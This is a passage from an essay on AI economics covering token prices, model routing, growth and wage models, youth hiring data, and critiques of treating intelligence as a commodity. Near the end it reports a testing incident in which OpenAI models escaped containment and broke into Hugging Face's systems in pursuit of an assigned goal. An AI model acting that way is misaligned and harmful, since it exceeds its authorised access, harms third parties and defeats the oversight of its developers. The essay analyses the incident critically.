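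Allowing for failures reduces Ergo's cost advantage over Opus from 10 times to 7.7 times. The Rundown AI advises customers to count human review as well. If an engineer's half-hour check adds $50 to every attempt, as in the earlier example, the cost per passed task becomes $78.61 for Ergo and $75.15 for Opus. Opus costs less per passed task if the check takes more than about 24 minutes.

Dividing by the pass rate also assumes that failures are random, so that another attempt might work. If that were true, and software could detect the failures automatically, giving Ergo a second try would raise its pass rate to 88% at an average cost of about $1.90 per task. That pass rate would be higher than Opus's, for less than a seventh of the price. But some tasks may be too hard for Ergo no matter how many times it tries. Opus passed about 20 more tasks in every 100, and if Ergo can never do those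 20, its low price doesn't help anyone who needs them done.

A sensible customer would use both models. If software can detect failures, the customer can send all 100 tasks to Ergo for $141, then the 35 or so that fail to Opus for about $488, though probably more because these tasks are harder. This should complete at least 85 tasks for $629, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. Ergo completes 65 of them, but more than three-quarters of the money is spent on Opus. The routine tasks are close to a commodity, but the customer still has to pay Anthropic's price for the others.

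### Prices, access and shortages at the frontier

OpenAI could ask 2.5 times as much for Astra as for Sol because it expected some buyers to see Astra as a different product, whereas a farmer who asked 2.5 times the market price for ordinary wheat would sell none. Buyers had reason to see a difference for certain jobs, such as learning unfamiliar games, but Astra scored no higher than Sol on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

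Other companies' prices don't follow a single pattern. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found in May that Google's prices had been tripling each year, while Anthropic's had stayed the same or, for its most powerful models, fallen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that the leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete in half of their attempts.

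Some of the most capable models aren't for sale. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Lawfare reported in October that the US government had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. One was Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded version of a more powerful model. Before the withdrawal, testers had found that it refused some requests and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8, and they couldn't always tell which model had answered. These safeguards may be a sensible precaution, but buyers of a commodity such as wheat expect to receive the grade they ordered every time.

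Hardware is scarce too. Altman said at the BlackRock conference that when computing power runs short, AI companies have to charge more or turn customers away. *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*, a newsletter report, also describes the scarcity of hardware, and states that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. In December, Android Authority cited the research firm IDC's estimate that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If hardware is still short after that increase in supply, demand must have grown enormously too.

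These shortages are good evidence against "too cheap to meter", but they don't show that intelligence isn't a commodity. Oil remains a commodity when a shortage raises its price. The restrictions and the differences in ability are a more serious problem for the commodity claim, because they prevent a buyer from replacing one supplier's product with another's.

### What this means for sellers' profits

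An ability that is new today may be a commodity in a year or two. Epoch AI found that the price of a given score falls by 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it, but by 32% per quarter two years later. If the faster rate lasted a whole year, a $100 job would cost $34 after three months and little more than $1 after twelve. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The study didn't test this explanation, and prices may also fall faster early on because engineers find the easiest savings first.

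Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that even AGI might not make its developers rich. If several companies reached it at about the same time, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the models, and most of the benefit would go to the businesses that used them. A drug company, for example, would profit from better drugs while its AI supplier earned very little. Dubach considers whether one company could get far enough ahead to dominate, but notes that past leads have lasted only months.

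A lead of a few months can still be worth a lot if customers badly need what only the leader can do, but the income from it has to pay for training the next model. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI research that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A company that stopped training new models would save that money, but its rivals would soon offer the same abilities for much less. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* expresses doubt that large profits are possible when an advantage is so brief.

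The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) says in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This may well help the companies keep their customers, but it does less for their profits, since a company that matches a low price earns little from each sale.

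Other companies can make money from cheap models without charging for them. Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it also sells computing power and designs its own chips, so it may profit when customers pay it to host the model. Strawman's *Commodified Intelligence* (2026), an essay for investors, predicts that most of the gains will go to companies that use AI to create new products. It compares AI with electricity, air travel and internet access. Investors first put their money into the suppliers of those services, but the essay argues that the businesses the services made possible did better.

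For now, hardware makers are in a stronger position than the developers of open models or their imitators. When companies sell similar models but need the same scarce chips, competition can hold down the price of the models while the price of the chips rises. As the models become more alike, more of the customers' money is likely to go to whoever owns the chips.

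## What cheap cognition would do to output, wages and jobs

The reasoning about cheap models and scarce chips also applies to a whole economy. Economists treat cognition as one input to production and estimate how much output would grow, and who would get the extra income, if it became cheaper or more plentiful. Their forecasts range from almost no extra growth to explosive growth, mainly because they disagree about how much work machines will take over and how much everything else will limit output.

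### Acemoglu's estimate

The simplest approach treats the economy as a list of tasks. When AI makes some of them cheaper, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving, a version of Hulten's theorem. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), or how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and capital. If AI cut the cost of tasks that make up 10% of the economy by 20%, TFP would rise by about 2%.

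Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to estimate that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He combined four numbers:

- AI can do or speed up about 20% of tasks.
- Employers will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%.
- Labour makes up just over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.

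Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought this might be too high because the early studies had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, so he lowered the figure to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

Three of the four inputs now look dated. The 27% is the average of two early results. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which Acemoglu also cites in his essay *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, people given ChatGPT finished simple writing tasks about 40% faster. In the other study, customer-support workers solved about 14% more problems an hour with an assistant based on GPT-3. In both cases AI helped a person do the job, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system for each job, whereas a general-purpose model spreads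 its development cost over millions of users.

The 20% figure relies on 2023 ratings of what language models could do. Economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France have since used Claude Opus 4.7 agents to score 16,740 work skills by how well the generative AI of April 2026 could perform them alone. On their scale of 0 to 100, accounting clerks and technicians score 99 and childminders 1, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*. This index uses different units from Acemoglu's, so we can't put it directly into his formula.

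Newer inputs might raise the estimate. If employers found it worth using AI for 60% of the exposed tasks, and it halved the labour cost of those tasks, the same calculation would give a gain of about 3.2% over ten years. This is nearly five times Acemoglu's figure but still only 0.3% a year, so better models alone would not produce a forecast of explosive growth with this method.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, above all research. His formula can include the money a drug company saves on its chemists' routine work, but not the value of a drug they would never have found without AI. The essay suggests that deep learning could double productivity growth just by letting more fields use computing power to make advances. This omission seems a more serious problem than the formula's old inputs, since research is where the models of 2026 have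 surprised people most.

### A worked example of a bottleneck

Acemoglu's method also works best for small changes. If cognition became ten times as plentiful, its share of the economy would itself change, and the result would depend on how well cognition can stand in for other things. Suppose output is

*Y* = (0.5·*C*<sup>*r*</sup> + 0.5·*P*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>

where *C* is cognition, *P* is everything else (machines, land, materials, physical work, permits), and both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces the other, is 1/(1 − *r*).

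At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, and ten times the cognition raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. As cognition grows without limit, the 0.05 term approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Other inputs limit output, just as an architecture firm with unlimited drawings still needs bricks and building plots. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, and ten times the cognition raises output to (0.5 × 3.16 + 0.5)², or 4.33. In this case, output can grow without limit as cognition increases.

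If markets are competitive, each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. The income then divides like this:

| | At the start | Ten times the cognition, elasticity 0.5 | Ten times the cognition, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.00 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| Income of everything else | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Income of all cognition | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.29 |
| Price of one unit of cognition | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.33 |

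The owners of whatever stays scarce gain in both cases. When cognition is a poor substitute for other things, these owners get 91% of all income, and the suppliers of cognition earn less in total even though they supply ten times as much. Someone who sells only their own thinking, at the market price, loses about 97% of their income at an elasticity of 0.5 and 34% at an elasticity of 2. Slow growth therefore doesn't protect office workers, who in this example do worst in the economy that grows least.

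Many people sell both inputs. A plumber diagnoses the leak and fixes it, and if diagnosis became cheap, more customers might be able to afford the repair. The example also assumes ten times as much *useful* cognition, which a tenfold drop in token prices would not necessarily provide.

### Weak links

Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think the economy is closer to the first case. They describe production as a chain of tasks with an elasticity below 1, so the weakest links limit the whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that we each have access to about 100 million times as many transistors as people in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrices to invert, however fast computers can invert them.

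When AI automates a project step by step, most of the speedup comes from the last few steps. Suppose a project has ten steps that take one day each. If AI makes five of them instant, the project takes five days and the firm works twice as fast. If AI makes nine instant, the project takes one day and the firm works ten times as fast. Improving the steps that are already instant doesn't make the project any faster.

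Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data and found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, machines double their relative productivity in about 23 years. Automation's benefit therefore comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They found that this shift accounts for around half of past economic growth, according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

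Their forecasts are cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, thinking that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

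Past data can't easily settle this dispute about timing, because a tractor or a welding robot improved one step of production at a time, while a general-purpose model can be used on many steps at once. Breadth matters more than depth here, because a system that is brilliant at half the steps leaves the other half as slow as before. One that is merely adequate at all of them might do more for output. Jones and Tonetti's slow-growth scenario requires only cheap machines that keep taking over more tasks, but explosive growth would require something close to AGI, probably with capable robots as well.

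Weak links may also make AI dangerous sooner. Jones notes that damaging a single link can be very harmful, so someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system.

### Wages if machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that no bottleneck requires human labor. He defines AGI as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power, a stricter standard than OpenAI's charter, which says "most". He divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

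Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Suppose an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes computing power that could earn $15 elsewhere. An employer who could use either would pay the bookkeeper at most $15. Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero, which can happen without wages falling. If a worker's pay stayed at $40,000 while output per worker rose from $80,000 to $8 million, labour's share would drop from 50% to 0.5%. Almost all the rest would go to the owners of computing power. If everybody stopped working, output would hardly change, which is what the paper's title refers to.

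Fortune (2026) highlights the more reassuring part of the argument, that much of today's work may never be worth automating because computing power has more important uses, such as reducing existential risks. That might keep people employed, but it wouldn't give them much bargaining power.

Restrepo's result depends on AGI. If even one essential kind of work still required people, it would be the scarce input in the worked example, and the people who did it could earn a large and growing share of income. The result also depends on a great deal of hardware. In their *Discussion* of his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe his predictions as applying to a world with both AGI and abundant computing resources.

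### Genius on demand

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a narrower labour market with two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty about whether it fits the case. Geniuses create new knowledge, at a cost that rises with its distance from what is already known. For example, finding the right drug dose between two that researchers have already tested is close to existing knowledge, while finding a treatment for a disease that nobody understands is far from it.

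When geniuses are scarce, an organisation should assign them mainly to questions at the boundaries of a field and leave questions halfway between known answers to routine workers. Once AI can also do genius work, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may displace routine workers completely, because a firm that can get a new, reliable answer to each question has little reason to pay someone to extend an existing one.

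The model doesn't require AGI. An AI that could create new knowledge only in chemistry might displace routine chemists while being useless to a law firm. But the model does require an AI that can create new knowledge in its field. Cheap AI that could only apply existing knowledge would also threaten routine workers, but it would do their work rather than make it unnecessary.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products, which happens only as fast as people and institutions can change. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they had redesigned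 their buildings and working methods around many small motors.

Their argument would apply to any useful technology with many applications, whether AGI or something much less capable. It is less convincing where customers can adopt AI without reorganising anything. Software engineers, for instance, took up coding agents within months. Hospitals and courts, however, have to deal with rules, liabilities and records that a better model doesn't remove.

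### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or assist. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its old level instead of 110%).

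Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks. Base pay barely changed, whereas in the simple models a fall in the price of cognition directly changes wages.

Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the study appeared, economists at Google blamed the gap on interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap persists when they control for occupations' exposure to rates, and that it widened from 15% to 19% over the past year, long after rates had peaked. But they found that the two kinds of occupation had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they control for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They call their results descriptive,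 not an estimate of what AI caused.

French hiring shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published on 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. For people over 50, the gap was 3.8 points, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Permanent hires of young software developers and engineers fell by 42%.

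These are large falls in hiring, but departures fell too, by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations. After changes of that size, a firm with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 each year would hire about 14 and lose about 15. It would hardly shrink, but it would hire six fewer young people a year. This fits the researchers' findings from about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 used AI intensively. The intensive users hired fewer young people, but their total employment did not fall significantly compared with other firms.

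Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) explains why this doesn't prove AI was responsible. The researchers measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened. Higher interest rates, the post-pandemic tech slump and the spread of remote work could also have contributed.

Statistics Canada found almost the reverse. Its economists used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs AI could more easily take over, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above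 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. The Canadian age group includes 15-year-olds with jobs in shops, and the American gap is weaker in survey data. Still, if AI were the main reason young people struggle to find work, it would be hard to explain why exposed jobs held up better in Canada. The American and French results make it likely that something has happened to entry-level office jobs, and the pattern by age and type of use makes AI a plausible part of the cause. None of the three studies shows a large overall loss of jobs.

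### What firms report

The results of employer surveys are no more dramatic. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), by two economists at the European Central Bank, uses a survey of about 5,000 firms. Firms that made significant use of AI were about 4% more likely to hire additional staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely to hire, and small firms drove most of that difference. AI may have created work at these firms, but firms that are already growing may also have more money to spend on AI.

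Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms between February and April. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, and 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using more AI was a lack of use cases (mentioned by 38% of firms). This may be because managers haven't looked very hard, but it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which someone has to work out how each business can use a technology.

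These firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, a moderate loss of jobs and no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, the gains will go to profits, the remaining employees or AI suppliers before they reach customers. Competition might lower prices sooner, as it has among AI companies. A reported productivity gain also may not raise profits, since a firm can save an hour of an employee's time and still pay for that hour.

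### From economic impact back to intelligence

Small productivity gains don't show that models lack general intelligence, though critics sometimes cite them as evidence of this, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues did with Acemoglu's forecast. Other inputs can limit output however capable the models are. In the worked example, at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited cognition of any quality only doubles output. Similarly, if a million brilliant engineers moved to a country with no spare factories or electricity, its output would rise very little at first.

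Slow adoption weakens the inference further. Suppose weak effects in the first few years are 80% likely if models have general intelligence and 90% likely if they don't. Someone who began at 50% confidence that models have it should drop only to 47% after seeing weak effects. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. That effect is therefore still poor evidence about whether models have general intelligence.

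A boom would not prove much either. If Jones and Tonetti are right, automation produced about half of past growth, through technologies such as looms, tractors and spreadsheets. Spending on AI can also raise output before anyone uses the models, and builders earn the same wages for a data centre even if its models turn out to be useless. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, attributes a third of American growth in 2025 to business investment in digital services and infrastructure, including data centres.

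Some economists therefore use the term transformative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define it as AI that raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical rate, whether or not it reaches human-level ability (described in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). As under OpenAI's charter, a collection of narrow systems could qualify, but a general intelligence without economic effects would not.

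We could learn more about intelligence from economic evidence by looking at jobs without the usual bottlenecks. Replacing a remote employee who works only through a computer, at a firm that already uses AI, requires no robot and often no new permit. If employers kept hiring people for such jobs at full salaries years after a cheap model became available, and had no legal or contractual reason to prefer a person, the model would probably lack some ability the job requires. We couldn't see this in national figures for output and employment, because they combine those jobs with others such as nursing and bricklaying.

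## Objections to treating intelligence as a commodity

Economists model cognition as an input that firms buy, like steel or electricity. Some critics object to that description and to the promises of AGI that often come with it. They think the word "commodity" hides something important about the people who supply knowledge, the companies that sell it, or the machines.

### Who benefits from talk of AGI

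*Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that promises of imminent AGI make one course of development seem inevitable. If one company doesn't build it, another will, so governments see little point in interfering and investors keep paying for larger data centres. The report also objects that the promised benefits are so vast that they can be used to justify any present harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving it, so we need more data centres. Unlike earlier technological fixes, this one comes with no account of how it would work.

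Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, add that vague promises of abundance help companies avoid accountability. They link such promises to a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives had passed. Private investment in AI is also highly concentrated in the United States, which accounted for $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion invested worldwide in 2025, or 83%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*.

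But a claim can be useful to the people who make it and still be true. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, and many of those drugs do work. The AI Now report's view of the technology has also aged badly. It wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also criticised FrontierMath for testing only clear, closed-ended questions. Models have since helped prove famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

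But the political objection doesn't depend on AGI being a myth. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of those jobs anyway.

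OpenAI's president announced the AGI era in 2026, but his announcement was not evidence that Astra could do those experts' work. A machine might design an excellent carbon tax, but legislators would still have to vote for it. Even if AGI is coming, anyone who argues that people can therefore stop working on a problem has to defend that conclusion separately.

The AI Now Institute goes too far when it says that warnings of human extinction also serve the industry by making AI sound powerful. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged companies to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development, which would hardly help the companies' investors.

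### Value choices in definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no definition of AGI can be neutral, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Health is another. To call somebody healthy is to report on the state of their body and also to say that this state is a good one. In the same way, anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. The paper identifies nine choices of this kind, which researchers often make without acknowledging them:

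| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Count work that people pay for, as in OpenAI's charter | Count other things that people value too |
| Embodiment | Leave out physical tasks | Include them, as in Wozniak's coffee test |
| Process or outcome | Require human-like ways of thinking | Judge only what the system achieves |
| Generality | Require competence at nearly everything | Require human-level results, however the abilities are arranged |
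| Individualism | Compare the system with one person | Compare it with a group, or with all of humanity |
| Goals | Count only success at given goals, as Legg and Hutter do | Include judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurability | Accept only what researchers can measure | Include things they can't measure |
| Tasks and benchmarks | Treat what language models do well as most important | Treat arithmetic and logic as essential |
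| The g factor | Look for a similar factor in machines | Doubt that the concept applies to them |

Whether an AI system counts as generally intelligent can depend on whom it is compared with. Chen and his co-authors compared models with individual people and concluded that AGI is already here. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, a far higher standard.

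The dispute over AGI is about facts as well as values. Whether a particular model has long-term memory is a factual question, even though the decision to count such memory depends partly on values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to have a say in the definition, for example through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies. This seems most reasonable when a definition has practical consequences. Under their old agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft could settle between themselves what counted as AGI, although OpenAI's charter says AGI should benefit all of humanity.

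### Polanyi's fictitious commodities

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic argument against treating human abilities as goods in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Its sixth chapter defines commodities as "objects produced for sale on the market", which differs from the usual economic definition, since even a tailor-made suit would qualify. People also buy and sell labour, land and money, but Polanyi called these fictitious commodities because nobody produces them for sale. Labour, for instance, is human activity that nobody can detach from the rest of a person's life or store until prices improve, so an employer who leaves labour unused also leaves a person unused.

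Polanyi thought that a society that left labour, land and money entirely to the market would destroy itself. In his account, nineteenth-century societies survived through a "double movement", in which markets in ordinary goods spread around the world while governments and other institutions restricted the markets in those three.

Human skill partly passes his test, because many people learn a skill such as accounting to sell it. But an accountant with ten years of training can't store that skill, as a seller stores goods, until demand returns. If the price of the skill falls by half, so does the income the accountant needs for expenses such as rent.

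By Polanyi's criteria, the tokens an AI model produces are genuine commodities, unlike labour. Companies build models and data centres to sell the output. They can store a model, copy it and run it elsewhere, and being idle doesn't harm a server the way unemployment harms a worker. Polanyi's objection to the market in labour therefore doesn't apply to selling tokens.

His argument does apply where machines and people compete. In Restrepo's model, a bookkeeper's wage can't stay above the value of the computing power that would replace the bookkeeper. Computing power, a genuine commodity, then helps set the price of labor, a fictitious one, and the harm falls on the bookkeeper. This is a better reason to protect the bookkeeper, with unemployment insurance or retraining, than to restrict the sale of tokens.

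The analogy partly holds for the material that models learn from. Marshall (2026), in *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation*, calls data a "fourth fictitious commodity", which people generate as they shop or order a taxi. Much of the text in training data also began as something other than a product, such as advice on a forum. But copying that advice takes none of the writer's time, so data lacks the feature of labour that worried Polanyi most.

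Burlamaqui (2025), in *Getting Polanyi Right*, points out that Polanyi conflated the claim that societies must not leave labour, land and money to unregulated markets with the claim that these things cannot become commodities at all. The second claim is hard to defend, since law and institutions have sustained labour markets for centuries. The first is a moral claim, and cheap machine cognition makes it more urgent.

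### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, doubt that AI companies are selling intelligence. They compare large models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies, which compress a great deal of information into a usable form. When wheat becomes scarce, for example, a baker can adjust to the higher price without knowing about the drought that caused it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

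This differs from Rao's claim that models contain mostly generic knowledge, because Farrell and colleagues are describing what kind of thing a model is. A technology for organising knowledge can produce something new. A market price reflects information that no single trader has, and Farrell and colleagues think models might similarly reveal patterns that no individual has noticed. Conversely, a person who knew only the answers to pub quizzes would have generic knowledge but would still have a mind.

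Proponents of the two views do share a worry about uniformity. Farrell and colleagues say that models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. They suggest having models with different perspectives debate each other. Farrell and Shalizi's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of comments that citizens send to a government agency. A model may accurately summarise 5,000 complaints about noise from a new road but miss the one letter that reports a fault in a bridge.

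The cultural-technology view also draws attention to the writers whose work made the tokens useful. They are easy to forget if we treat intelligence as a commodity and think only of companies selling tokens to customers. Farrell and colleagues note that writers and distributors need each other but have opposing interests, because distributors profit from getting information cheaply. Local newspapers have already suffered from this conflict.

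The view is weaker when it denies that models are agents. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and devise new goals. In 2025 they thought AI systems were very far from having these abilities. "Very far" no longer seems right after Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which test most of these abilities on a small scale, although discovering a game's goal is easier than inventing a worthwhile one. A model can also be both an agent and an organiser of other people's knowledge, as a librarian is.

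### Products that pursue goals

Kirgis argues that the AI industry has moved from selling intelligence, meaning systems that only answer, to selling agency, meaning systems that act. The word "commodity" can make a system that acts sound as inert as a sack of wheat, which hides questions about safety and responsibility.

Rao largely dismisses those questions. He ends *Commodity Intelligence* by warning against worrying about "incoherent and ill-posed thought experiments" instead of using the remarkable machines we have. This follows from his main argument, that people have confused generally available knowledge with divine omniscience. If the idea of an omniscient machine is confused, it is pointless to worry about what such a machine would do.

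An incident two months after his essay did not require omniscient AI. Gokmen's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI was assessing several models in a controlled setting when they escaped it, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were pursuing an objective that OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers intend, and the coverage of the company's safeguards.

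The incident is only weak evidence for predictions of human extinction, but it strongly suggests that the subject is more than a thought experiment. Rao himself compares AI to markets and weather, and people prepare for hurricanes even though hurricanes have no minds. The choice about goals in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' taxonomy also matters here, because if intelligence is only success at given goals, breaking into another company's computers to do well on a test could count in a model's favour.

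The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* argues that words such as "agent" and "message" exaggerate what the systems are and distract from the economics of the industry. Yet the article also describes the systems as coordinating, and perhaps stealing credentials, to win. That behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning a goal, whether or not the systems have anything like human intentions.

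The word "agent" can obscure responsibility too. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns that describing AI in human terms may lead to misplaced trust and unclear accountability. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built the models, set the objective and ran the test, so responsibility was fairly clear. It would be much less clear if a customer set the objective, one company supplied the harness, and another hosted an open model trained by a third. Such arrangements become more likely when customers treat models as interchangeable and switch between them to save money.

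A commodity can still need strict safety rules. Traders buy and sell ammonium nitrate, and governments regulate how companies store it because it can explode. But an AI agent, unlike a chemical, can look for ways around its restrictions, so the rules also have to cover what it may do to complete its task.

### The case for the commodity framing

The commodity framing directs attention to who can get AI, what it costs and whether customers can change supplier. These questions are useful partly because they are ordinary. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand. Even a school that doesn't understand how a model works can ask what it will cost next year, or what happens if the supplier withdraws it.

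People can describe intelligence as a commodity and still hold opposite views of the market. Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, thinks AI is unlikely to become a monopoly, because the leading companies are close in quality and open models are not far behind. He also sees no obvious network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, expects organisations that used to hire experts to rent expertise from the few companies that can afford the data centres. He compares today's token prices to the low prices that railways and digital platforms used to attract customers before becoming hard to avoid.

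Falling prices alone can't settle this disagreement, since Timcke also expects low prices at first. A better test would be whether customers can still leave when a supplier raises prices. They probably can for routine work, but they have fewer alternatives for the hardest tasks, so Timcke's worry is more serious there.

Competition also depends on who defines the grades. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could then mix good grain with worse until the blend just reached the better grade. If the top grade required a quality score of 80, an owner could mix 100 bushels that scored 90 with 50 that scored 65 and sell all 150 as top grade, because the average would be nearly 82. The farmers who had sold the 50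 bushels at the lower price would get none of the gain.

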